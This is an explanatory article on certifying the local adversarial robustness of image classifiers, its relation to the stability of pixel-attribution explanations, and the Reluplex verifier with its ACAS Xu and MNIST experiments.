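# Certifying the Local Adversarial Robustness of Image Classifiers, and Its Relation to the Stability of Explanations

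## What a robustness certificate says, and what a stable explanation is

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and gives it one label from a fixed list, such as "panda" or "stop sign". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from examples, so nobody can check them by reading their code. Two bodies of research aim to make them more trustworthy. One looks for proofs, called local robustness certificates, that small changes to a picture cannot change its label. The other produces explanations of single predictions, often maps of the pixels that mattered most, and studies whether those explanations stay nearly the same when the picture changes slightly. Whether robustness and stable explanations go together, as researchers have often assumed, depends on exactly what each one guarantees.

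### From pixels to a label

To a computer, a picture is a list of numbers. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has three brightness values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers, usually rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The classifier is a function that turns this list into one score per class, and its label is the class with the highest score. The margin is the score of the predicted class minus the highest score of any other class. If a picture scores 5.1 for "panda" and 4.4 for the next best class, the margin is 0.7, and the label stays "panda" as long as this margin is above zero.

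The function works in layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant, and applies a simple function to the result, as *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes. In the networks studied in that paper, that simple function is the ReLU, max(0, z), which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. A ReLU is active when its input is positive and inactive otherwise. As long as no ReLU switches between the two states, the whole network is a linear function of the pixels.

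Small changes to an image can greatly reduce the margin. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) took a photograph that GoogLeNet, a large image classifier of the time, labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They moved each input value up or down by 0.007, which on GoogLeNet's number scale is the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet labelled the new picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, according to *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists that reprints the example. The two pictures look the same to a person. A picture altered in this way to produce a wrong label is called an adversarial example.

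Goodfellow and colleagues choose the direction of each tiny step from the gradient, the rate at which the network's error changes as each input value changes. In a linear function, moving one input by ε in the worst direction shifts the score by ε times the size of that input's weight, and the shifts from all the inputs add up. With 150,528 inputs, an average weight size of 0.01 and ε = 0.007, the score moves by about 10.5. The effects of random steps of the same size mostly cancel out, so ordinary noise seldom exposes the weakness.

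### The perturbation ball

The ℓ∞ norm measures the size of a change to a picture by the largest change to any single value, so a perturbation ball of radius ε contains every picture whose values each differ from the original's by at most ε. Image files usually store brightness in whole steps from 0 to 255. The common choice ε = 8/255 allows a change of eight steps, so a red value of 100 may end up anywhere from 92 to 108, and every other value in the picture may change by as much at the same time.

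The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a bound on it limits the combined change across the whole image. In a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels (3,072 values), changing every value by 8/255 produces an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74. An ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 excludes that image but includes one in which a single value has changed by half its full range. Radii under different norms are therefore not comparable.

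Katz and colleagues define local robustness as follows, with N for the network and x₀ for the picture (they write δ for the radius):

for every x, ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε ⇒ N(x) = N(x₀)

A classifier is locally robust at a picture if its smallest margin anywhere in the ball of radius ε around that picture is positive. This property has two drawbacks. It need not carry over to any other picture, and someone has to choose ε. A picture deep inside the "panda" region should tolerate a large radius, while one near the border between two classes may reasonably tolerate almost none.

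Goodfellow and colleagues give one rationale for the choice of ε, which is that a classifier has no good reason to react to differences smaller than 1/255, since the image file discards them anyway. For MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, they use an ε as high as 0.25, because nearly every pixel is either ink or blank paper and people can still read the altered digits. So ε is a human judgement about which changes should not matter, and it cannot be derived by proof.

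The ball also leaves out many changes that can happen to an image. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) separates robustness to deliberate attack from robustness to corruption such as blur, rain or a change of brightness. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel can change the values along sharp edges by far more than 8/255, so an ℓ∞ certificate at that radius does not cover such a shift.

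### Attack, proof and error

One way to assess robustness is to attack the network and count the successes. Against an MNIST network, Goodfellow and colleagues' method at ε = 0.25 produced a wrong label for 89.4% of the altered digits. After they trained the same kind of network on such examples, the figure fell to 17.9%. This is progress against one attack, but a better attack might succeed more often. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurring pattern in which a new defence withstands known attacks and then fails against stronger or better-tuned ones.

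A verifier is a program that takes a network, a picture and a radius, and tries either to find a picture in the ball with a different label or to prove that none exists. Such a picture is called a counterexample, and such a proof is called a certificate. A successful attack gives an upper bound on the distance to the nearest picture with a different label, and a certificate gives a lower bound. For example, if an attack changes the label at a distance of 6/255 and a verifier proves that no change within 2/255 can, the nearest picture with a different label is between 2/255 and 6/255 away.

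A sound verifier never certifies an image that is not locally robust, and a complete one always reaches a definite answer if given enough time. Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, and many verifiers give up completeness for speed, returning "unknown" when their approximations are too coarse. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports on the field's annual contest, whose scoring prioritizes soundness. A typical task consists of one image, one ε and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150 points.

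Even a sound proof usually applies to an idealised network, because many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round. Ladner and colleagues explain that an image very close to the boundary between two labels can receive either one, depending on the software and the order of the calculations. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample must lie exactly inside the ball. If its outputs violate the property only when a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed, the tool keeps its points, but its answer cannot overturn another tool's proof.

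Some certificates don't need a search. Suppose that changing the picture moves the network's vector of scores at most L times as far as the picture itself moves, with both distances measured in ℓ2. The smallest such L is the Lipschitz constant. The label then stays the same for any change up to the margin divided by √2·L, where the √2 allows for one score falling while its rival rises. For example, a margin of 0.7 with L = 1 guarantees a radius of about 0.49. Other methods draw random samples and certify a radius only with a stated probability.

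Brau and colleagues stress that neither robustness nor certifiability implies the other. A network may resist every attack even when there is no practical way to prove that it does. A linear classifier is easy to certify because a simple formula gives its exact safe radius, but that radius may be tiny.

A certificate also doesn't show that the label is correct. If the network classifies a panda as a gibbon, a valid certificate guarantees that the label stays "gibbon" throughout the ball. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that are correctly classified and certified at a stated radius. Suppose a network labels 90 of 100 test images correctly, and a verifier certifies 70 images, 4 of which are mislabeled. Certified accuracy is then 66%. If an attack succeeds on 20 of the 90 correctly labeled images, true robust accuracy is at most 70%, and the remaining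 four images are undecided.

### Kinds of explanation

An attribution map, or saliency map, gives every pixel a score for how much it mattered to the prediction. The oldest kind for neural networks is the gradient map, which scores each pixel by how steeply the predicted class's score rises or falls as that pixel changes. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) divides each pixel's score by the sum over all pixels, so that only relative importance remains.

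A gradient can understate how much an input matters. *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera et al., 2021) gives a one-input example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat after that. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so a gradient map gives the input no importance, although lowering the input to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

Integrated gradients fix this by averaging the slope along a straight line from a neutral baseline, such as a black image, to the input, and multiplying that average by the distance between them. Between 0 and 2, the slope is 1 for half the way and 0 for the other half, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, the whole change in the output.

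Removal methods measure the effect of removing pixels instead of using slopes. Occlusion removes one pixel and records how far the score drops, which in the example is again f(2) − f(0) = 1. The network cannot run with a pixel missing, so the method must replace it with another value. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) compares using a fixed baseline value with averaging over values drawn from the data. More elaborate methods, such as Shapley values, remove many different groups of pixels and average each pixel's contribution across them.

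A set of sufficient pixels, by contrast, comes with a guarantee about the label. *VERIX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) looks for pixels that, when held fixed, keep the label unchanged however the others vary by up to ε. *FAME* (2026) calls such a set an "abductive explanation" and notes that the whole image always qualifies, so the useful sets are the small ones. For a handwritten 2, the set in *VERIX* includes strokes of the digit and some of the empty background, because ink there could turn the 2 into a 0 or a 3.

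Computing such a set requires a verifier, and *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the standard definition assumes a complete verifier. With an incomplete one, some pixels are shown neither to be irrelevant nor to matter.

### How much has an explanation changed?

Most measures of stability compare the maps of the original picture and a slightly altered one. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) lists three that compare rankings: the overlap of the top k pixels, Spearman's rank correlation and Kendall's. Spearman's correlates the pixels' ranks in the two maps, and Kendall's depends on how many pairs of pixels keep their order. *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) adds cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two maps treated as vectors.

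Measures of explanation stability can disagree. If the scores of a four-pixel image change from 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 to 0.3, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, the top-1 overlap is zero because a different pixel now has the highest score, but the top-2 overlap is complete. Spearman's correlation is 0.8 and cosine similarity is about 0.97. A claim that a map is stable therefore means little without the measure used and, for top-k overlap, the value of k.

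Other measures use the distance between maps. Max-Sensitivity, which *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) applies to image classifiers, is the largest distance between the original map and the maps of nearby pictures. The paper estimates it from 50 altered copies. A small value from 50 copies does not rule out a larger change elsewhere in the ball, just as a failed attack on a label does not rule out a successful one. David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola divide the change in the map by the change in the picture and take the largest ratio, counting only neighbours with the same predicted label.

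Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, object that a network may reach the same label through different internal computations, and that a faithful map should change when it does. Stability also does not make a map correct, since a method that returned the same map for every image would be perfectly stable but useless.

### Does one imply the other?

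If a picture is certified, every neighbour in the ball has the same label. The first question is whether every neighbour must also have much the same explanation. Ghorbani and colleagues illustrate why this matters with a tissue image that a classifier labels malignant. If a visually identical image gets the same label but a map that highlights another region, a doctor may take the biopsy from the wrong place. Ghorbani and colleagues found such pairs for several kinds of map. The converse question is whether a picture whose explanation barely changes across the ball must also keep the same label there.

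Researchers disagree about whether classification robustness and explanation robustness are correlated. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?*, dispute the positive correlation that they say earlier work widely assumed. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, prove that two models can get the same result on every prediction-based check and still differ greatly in their explanations. The models they use differ only in the weight on one input that is always zero in the certification data.

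They include certified robustness among the checks their theorem covers, but this is doubtful because a perturbation ball also contains images that never occur in the data. In some of these images, an input that is always zero in the data is nonzero. A large enough weight on that input then changes the label, and a verifier can detect the change.

Whether a robustness certificate implies a stable explanation, or the reverse, may well depend on the type of explanation, because each type depends on a different feature of the network. A label certificate guarantees that the margin stays positive but doesn't limit the network's slopes, so it doesn't guarantee a stable gradient map, which consists only of slopes. Removal scores are differences between the network's outputs. Lin and colleagues show that the stability of these scores, with a fixed baseline, follows from the network's Lipschitz constant,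 which is also used to convert a margin into a certified radius. Conversely, a stable map that has been divided by its own sum doesn't guarantee a robust label, because it contains no information about how steep the score is or how close the runner-up class is.

A set of sufficient pixels is defined by whether the label stays the same when those pixels are held fixed and the others vary within ε. If the whole image is locally robust at radius ε, no pixel needs to be held fixed, so the explanation is the empty set. Wu and colleagues remark that only a larger ε would then yield a meaningful explanation. When the set is not empty, it still guarantees only the label around one particular image. A neighbouring image has a different ε-ball around it, so its set of sufficient pixels may also differ.

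## Exact proofs for small networks with Reluplex

Reluplex is a complete verifier for ReLU networks, meaning that it never returns "unknown" if given enough time. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Reluplex* and applied it to networks of 300 ReLUs, when other dedicated tools could handle a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. The networks produce advice for aircraft from five sensor readings rather than images, but the method does not depend on what the inputs represent.

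### From a robustness question to a list of constraints

A constraint solver looks for variable values that satisfy every constraint in a list. To put a network into this form, Katz and colleagues give each ReLU two variables, b for its input and f for its output. The input is a weighted sum, which becomes a linear equation such as b = 0.8x₁ − 0.3x₂ + 0.1, and each ReLU adds the constraint f = max(0, b).

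Reluplex can encode an ℓ∞ ball using only a lower and an upper bound on each input, ε below and ε above its original value. It can also encode an ℓ1 ball, which limits the sum of the absolute changes, because ReLUs can compute absolute values: |z| = max(0, z) + max(0, −z). It cannot encode an ℓ2 ball, because the definition contains squares.

To prove that a label cannot change within a ball around an input, the solver takes the negation of that property and searches the ball for an input where some other label wins. If it finds values that satisfy all the constraints, the query is satisfiable, and the input values are a counterexample that anyone can check by running the network. If no such values exist for any other label, the query is unsatisfiable and the network is locally robust at the center of the ball.

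Without the ReLUs, this would be easy, because computers solve large systems of linear inequalities quickly. A ReLU is linear only within each of its two states. In the active state, b ≥ 0 and f = b, and in the inactive state, b ≤ 0 and f = 0. A naive solver can fix every ReLU in one state, solve the resulting linear problem, and repeat this for every combination of states. With n ReLUs there are up to 2ⁿ combinations, which is 1,024 for 10 ReLUs and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300.

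Many of those combinations never occur for any input. A network divides its input space into linear regions, on each of which it is a single linear function. According to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025), a network with ℓ layers, d inputs and at most n units per hidden layer has at most on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) such regions. For five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 units, that is roughly 10⁵¹, far fewer than 10⁹⁰ but still too many to try. Because the number of inputs is in the exponent, the bound for a picture with 784 pixels exceeds the total number of combinations and so rules none of them out.

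### Why the worst case is hard

Katz and colleagues prove that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, and it is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can also be quickly translated into it. A verification method that is fast for all ReLU networks would therefore give fast methods for thousands of other problems, for which researchers have found none in decades.

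The proof translates 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each with three literals, and a literal is a true-or-false variable or its negation. The question is whether some assignment makes at least one literal true in every clause. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU computes whether a clause with literals q₁, q₂ and q₃ holds:

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

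If all three literals are 0, then y = 1 − 1 = 0. If one is 1, then y = 1 − 0 = 1. If two or three are 1, the expression inside the ReLU is negative, so the ReLU returns 0 and y is still 1. A negated variable enters as 1 − x, which needs no ReLU. The network's output is the sum of all the clause values. The query is whether this sum can equal the number of clauses, which is possible exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment.

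The remaining difficulty is that a network's inputs can take any value between 0 and 1. To try to force each input x close to 0 or 1, Katz and colleagues added a small circuit that computes max(0, c − x) + max(0, x − 1 + c) for a tiny constant c, and required its output to lie between 0 and c. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, showed that this requirement excludes no value of x between 0 and 1. At x = ½, for example, both terms are 0, which the requirement allows. Their replacement, max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½, equals 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1. They note that Katz and colleagues also repaired the circuit, slightly differently, in an extended version of the original paper.

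Sälzer and Lange found a second gap, in the argument that the problem belongs to NP. The original proof uses the input itself as the solution to check, but an input is a list of real numbers, and the proof doesn't show that some solution can be written with reasonably few digits. Sälzer and Lange use the state of each ReLU instead. Fixing those states leaves a linear problem, which a computer can solve quickly. Verification is therefore also fast for any class of networks with a bounded number of ReLUs, so the difficulty comes from the ReLUs and not from the infinite number of inputs.

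The repaired theorem holds even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. Its input region, where every input ranges over [0, 1], is an ordinary ℓ∞ ball of radius ½ around the point where all inputs equal ½.

A worst-case theorem may rest on contrived examples, such as networks built from logical formulas, which are very different from networks trained on data. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) tests whether the hard cases depend on exact weights. According to the summary in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026), verification remains hard when independent random noise changes every parameter, unless randomized algorithms can solve all NP problems efficiently. This rules out the idea that hard networks are isolated cases, but it does not show that trained networks are hard to verify. Experiments are needed to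 measure how hard they are.

The 3-SAT construction has since been used to test verifiers for bugs. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark in the 2026 verification contest that encodes 100 random 3-SAT formulas, half of them satisfiable, as networks. The right answers are known in advance, so any verifier that gets one wrong must contain a bug.

### How Reluplex searches

Reluplex extends simplex, a standard algorithm for solving systems of linear constraints. Simplex stores a current value, a lower bound and an upper bound for every variable. It also stores a table of equations, called the tableau, which expresses some variables (the basic ones) as weighted sums of the others.

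Simplex has two main operations. An update changes the value of a non-basic variable and recalculates the basic ones so that all the equations stay true. A pivot rearranges an equation so that a basic variable and a non-basic one swap roles. When a basic variable lies outside its bounds, simplex pivots it with a non-basic variable whose own bounds allow it to move in the direction needed, then updates the first variable to bring it back within its bounds. If there is no such non-basic variable, the constraints have no solution.

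Reluplex starts by ignoring the ReLUs, so f = max(0, b) may temporarily fail to hold. Once every variable is within its bounds, the algorithm picks a ReLU that violates this equation and repairs it by updating b or f, after a pivot if both are basic. The repair may push another variable out of bounds, which further simplex steps then correct.

Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one input x, two ReLUs and one output y. The first ReLU receives x and the second receives −x, and y is the sum of their outputs. The network therefore computes |x|, which is the same as x when x is not negative. The query asks whether an input in [0, 1] can produce an output in [0.5, 1], and the answer is plainly yes. Three extra variables, whose bounds are both 0, represent the equations:

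- a₁ = b₁ − x
- a₂ = b₂ + x
- a₃ = y − f₁ − f₂

At the start every variable is 0 and a₁, a₂ and a₃ are basic.

| Step | x | y | b₁ | f₁ | b₂ | f₂ | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| 1. Update y to 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | a₃ is not 0 |
| 2. Pivot a₃ with f₁, update a₃ to 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | f₁ ≠ max(0, b₁) |
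| 3. Repair the ReLU: update b₁ to 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | a₁ is not 0 |
| 4. Pivot a₁ with x, update a₁ to 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | a₂ is not 0 |
| 5. Pivot a₂ with b₂, update a₂ to 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | nothing |

In step 2, for instance, the pivot turns the third equation into f₁ = y − f₂ − a₃, so lowering a₃ from 0.5 to 0 raises f₁ to 0.5. After step 5 both ReLU constraints hold, since max(0, 0.5) = 0.5 and max(0, −0.5) = 0. Reluplex returns "satisfiable" with x = 0.5, without splitting any ReLU into active and inactive cases.

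Proving that no solution exists relies more on tightening the bounds. If an equation expresses one variable as a weighted sum of others, the bounds on the others also limit that variable. Suppose the input range in the example is [0, 0.4] instead. Then b₁ = x lies between 0 and 0.4, so the first ReLU is active and f₁ is at most 0.4. The second ReLU receives −x, which is never positive, so f₂ = 0. The output is therefore at most 0.4, below the required minimum of 0.5, so the query is unsatisfiable.

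When repairs and bounds do not determine whether the query is satisfiable, Reluplex splits the problem in two, with one ReLU active in one half and inactive in the other. The query is unsatisfiable only if both halves are. Katz and colleagues split on a ReLU only after five repairs or pivots of its input-output pair, a threshold they chose by experiment. In their tests, splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough for the tightened bounds to determine whether each of the others was active or inactive.

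They also save work when a contradiction appears deep in the search. If it appears after eight nested splits but the fifth split caused it, the algorithm can undo the last three at once, without trying their other halves.

The amount of splitting a proof needs depends on how many ReLUs are unstable in the region, and this number can differ between networks that compute the same function. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark that comes from Relusplitter, a tool that rewrites a network so that it gives the same outputs but has more unstable ReLUs, which makes the same property harder to prove.

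Reluplex is sound and complete in exact arithmetic, but the implementation that Katz and colleagues ran is not strictly sound because it uses floating-point arithmetic. They estimate that exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower, and a large network can require millions of pivots. The program measures the accumulated rounding error after every 5,000 pivots and rebuilds the tableau from the original equations if the error exceeds 10⁻⁶. Most of their experiments needed two rebuilds or fewer, but they state that this safeguard only increases confidence in the answers and does not guarantee them. A counterexample is easy to confirm by running the network on it, but Reluplex offers no such check for an "unsatisfiable" answer. Later work on its successor, Marabou, addresses this gap.

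### Tests on a collision-avoidance system

The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The original version looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. An experimental version replaced the table with 45 neural networks that need less than 3 megabytes in total.

Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, the angle towards it, its heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. Two further quantities, the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, determine which of the 45 networks to use. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs and outputs five scores, one for each possible piece of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The recommended advice is the one with the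 lowest score.

Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight simple queries, each about whether one output could reach a certain value. Every solver had four hours per query. The general-purpose solvers were four SMT solvers, which combine logical case analysis with arithmetic, and Gurobi, a commercial optimizer. For Gurobi, they encoded each ReLU using a pair of yes-or-no variables that switch between its two linear halves.

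| Solver | Queries solved (of 8) | Time per solved query |
|---|---|---|
| CVC4 | 0 | – |
| Z3 | 0 | – |
| Yices | 2 | 1 and 37 s |
| MathSAT | 2 | 2,040 and 9,780 s |
| Gurobi | 3 | 1 s each |
| Reluplex | 8 | 2 to 93 s |

Judging by its logs, Gurobi appears to have run out of time on the other five because it had to split into cases, which it avoided on the queries it solved quickly. But all eight queries were satisfiable, so this comparison measures how quickly the solvers find an example, not how well they prove that none exists.

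One of the ten safety properties tested states that if the other aircraft is far away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold. Reluplex proved this for 41 of the 45 networks and ran out of time on the other four. The 41 proofs took 394,517 seconds in total, or about 2.7 hours each on average. They needed around 37,000 splits per network, far fewer than the 2³⁰⁰ combinations, but this is still slow for a network with five inputs.

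Reluplex also found violations. For one network, it produced an input where the advice differed from the lookup table's, confirming a discrepancy already seen in simulations. A different property failed on 35 of 36 networks, but the researchers later judged that behaviour acceptable because the networks are meant to favour repeating their previous advice. The specification was wrong in that case, and a verifier cannot detect that kind of mistake.

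Katz and colleagues tested one network for local robustness, using five arbitrary inputs and five ℓ∞ radii. In the table below, "yes" means that Reluplex proved local robustness, and "no" means that it found a counterexample.

| Input | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.075 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.025 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no, 135 s | no, 239 s | no, 24 s | yes, 609 s | yes, 57 s |
| 2 | yes, 5,880 s | yes, 1,167 s | yes, 285 s | yes, 57 s | yes, 5 s |
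| 3 | yes, 863 s | yes, 436 s | yes, 99 s | yes, 53 s | yes, 1 s |
| 4 | no, 2 s | no, 977 s | no, 1,168 s | yes, 656 s | yes, 7 s |
| 5 | yes, 14,560 s | yes, 4,344 s | yes, 1,331 s | yes, 221 s | yes, 6 s |

Reluplex gave a definite answer to all 25 queries, 19 of them proofs, in a total of about nine hours. For inputs 1 and 4, the largest safe radius lies between 0.025 and 0.05, and repeatedly halving that interval would locate it to any desired precision. Proofs took much longer for larger balls, which leave more ReLUs unstable. For input 5, increasing the radius tenfold raised the time from 6 seconds to about four hours. Five hand-picked inputs cannot show how robust the network is overall, and these radii limit changes in distances, angles and speeds, so they are not comparable with a radius of 8/255 for an image.

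ACAS Xu is still a standard test but no longer a very demanding one. The 2026 contest included 186 ACAS Xu queries with a limit of 116 seconds each, whereas Ladner and colleagues report that the original runs took seconds to days and that some queries never finished. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) lists an ACAS Xu query that six tools each proved in 1.6 to 18.2 seconds. Faster hardware explains part of the speedup, as do newer methods that compute bounds on graphics processors and split only where the bounds are too loose.

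### Limiting the scores instead of the label

Local robustness covers one input at a time, each with its own radius. In their companion paper on adversarial robustness, Katz and colleagues consider two alternatives that limit how far the scores can move. They write C(N, x, ℓ) for the score that network N gives to label ℓ on input x, and call it the network's confidence in that label. With ε for the radius, as before, and γ for the largest permitted change in a score (they write δ and ε), a network is globally robust in a region D if:

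for all x₁, x₂ in D, ‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ε ⇒ |C(N, x₁, ℓ) − C(N, x₂, ℓ)| < γ for every label ℓ

The other alternative applies the same limit around a single input x₀, which makes it a confidence-bounded form of local robustness:

for all x, ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε ⇒ |C(N, x, ℓ) − C(N, x₀, ℓ)| < γ for every label ℓ

A definition of global robustness has to refer to scores, because no classifier with more than one label could satisfy a definition based only on labels. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) explain in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* that any such classifier has a boundary between labels, and two inputs on opposite sides of it can be arbitrarily close.

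A proof of global robustness would cover infinitely many inputs, but it is much harder to obtain. Both x₁ and x₂ can vary, so the query must contain two copies of the network, with twice as many ReLUs. The region D is also larger than the small ball used for local robustness, so tightened bounds fix fewer ReLUs as active or inactive in advance. In 2017, Reluplex could verify local robustness for networks with several hundred units, but global robustness only for networks with a few dozen.

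Katz and colleagues therefore recommended the confidence-bounded local form. It needs only one copy of the network, and the small ball still lets Reluplex settle many ReLUs early. They also preferred it to ordinary local robustness because it makes sense even for an input near a boundary between labels, where a tiny change may legitimately alter the label but should not change the scores much. It may be possible to use the same ε and γ for every input. They left open how to choose those values and which inputs to test.

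They tested this form on one ACAS Xu network at a radius of 0.018, using five arbitrary inputs and three values of γ. Each cell gives the result, followed by the time on one machine and on five in parallel.

| Input | γ = 0.01 | γ = 0.02 | γ = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no, 5 s / 5 s | no, 7,548 s / 785 s | yes, 38,161 s / 9,145 s |
| 2 | yes, 1,272 s / 277 s | yes, 989 s / 248 s | yes, 747 s / 191 s |
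| 3 | yes, 460 s / 103 s | yes, 480 s / 134 s | yes, 400 s / 93 s |
| 4 | no, 17 s / 17 s | yes, 774 s / 249 s | yes, 512 s / 132 s |
| 5 | yes, 1,479 s / 333 s | yes, 1,115 s / 259 s | yes, 934 s / 230 s |

Most queries took minutes, but input 1 took more than ten hours on one machine at γ = 0.03. The largest change in its scores is between 0.02 and 0.03, so the queries at γ = 0.02 and γ = 0.03 both tested values close to the true maximum, and only tight bounds can settle such queries.

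The confidence-bounded form does not replace a label certificate. If every score changes by less than γ, the gap between the winning score and its closest rival can shrink by almost 2γ, so the label is guaranteed to stay the same only if the margin at x₀ is at least 2γ. Conversely, a label can stay the same while its score rises by much more than γ. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, similarly object to defining global robustness as a limit on scores, which they say misses whether the label changes, the property that matters for a classifier.

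For explanations, a limit on how much the network's outputs change can be more useful than a guarantee that the label stays the same. If a network is globally robust on a region that contains both the original images and the copies with one pixel replaced, the occlusion scores of two images within ε of each other differ by less than 2γ, because each score is the difference between two outputs and each output changes by less than γ. Local robustness does not guarantee this, because replacing a pixel usually moves the image outside the ball around x₀. Neither form of robustness guarantees a stable gradient map, because a function can have steep slopes while its value barely changes.

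Later work on global robustness again requires labels to stay the same, but exempts inputs on which the network is uncertain. Athavale and colleagues define a network's confidence as the probability it gives to its chosen label, and require that no change within ε alters the label of any input classified with confidence above a threshold. Their tool proved this for a 300-ReLU ACAS Xu network with ε = 0.001, over a restricted range of inputs. The proof took 182 seconds for a threshold of 0.99 and 6,742 seconds for 0.7, and at 0.6 the tool timed out after two hours. The previous tool for this property had handled networks of up to 15 ReLUs.

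Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen apply a similar idea to small image classifiers, using the margin to measure confidence. They look for the smallest margin above which a given kind of change can never alter the label. In one test on a handwritten-digit classifier, the change was a black square of 3 by 3 pixels in the centre of the image. Their tool found the exact margin above which no image labelled "2" could become a "3". Marabou, with the same three-hour limit, left a wide gap between its lower and upper bounds. The guarantee covers every possible image, including meaningless noise, so the margin may be larger than necessary for real digits.

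## Marabou, larger image networks and checkable proofs

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) used Reluplex to find the true minimum distance to an adversarial example for a small image classifier. This let them measure how close attacks come to that minimum.

### How close attacks come to the minimum

Their network for MNIST digits had 72 ReLUs in three hidden layers, about 20,000 weights and 97% accuracy. For each of ten test images, they searched for the nearest image that the network classified as each of the nine other digits, 90 searches in all. Each search started from an adversarial example found by the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses gradients to make the change to the image as small as it can.

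Suppose that example lies at a distance of 0.042. Reluplex then checks the ball of radius 0.021. If it finds a counterexample, that becomes the closest known example, and if it proves there is none, the minimum distance must be larger than 0.021. The search keeps halving the interval until it is narrower than 0.001, which takes at most six queries.

Carlini and colleagues repeated the searches under the ℓ1 norm and on a second network, trained on attacked images (adversarial training). The distances below are averages over the searches that finished, and the last column gives the average of the individual searches' gaps.

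| Training | Norm | Finished (of 90) | Attack's distance | True minimum | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | ℓ∞ | 38 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Standard | ℓ1 | 6 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarial | ℓ∞ | 81 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarial | ℓ1 | 64 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

Few of the ℓ1 searches on the standard network finished, because measuring an ℓ1 distance takes one extra ReLU per pixel, which adds 784 ReLUs to a network that has 72.

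On average the attack came close to the minimum distance, but in many individual cases the nearest adversarial example was 30% or 40% closer than the one the attack had found. Gradient descent had started in the wrong direction and settled in a local minimum. When Carlini and colleagues first moved the image slightly towards the true nearest example, the attack found it, but random first steps did not help much. Testing only with attacks will therefore make some images appear robust when they are not.

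The 11.6% for the standard network comes only from the 38 of 90 searches that finished, which were the easier ones. The attack's adversarial examples were at an average distance of 0.042 in those 38 searches, compared with 0.063 in all 90, so the gap is largely unknown for images whose adversarial examples are farther away.

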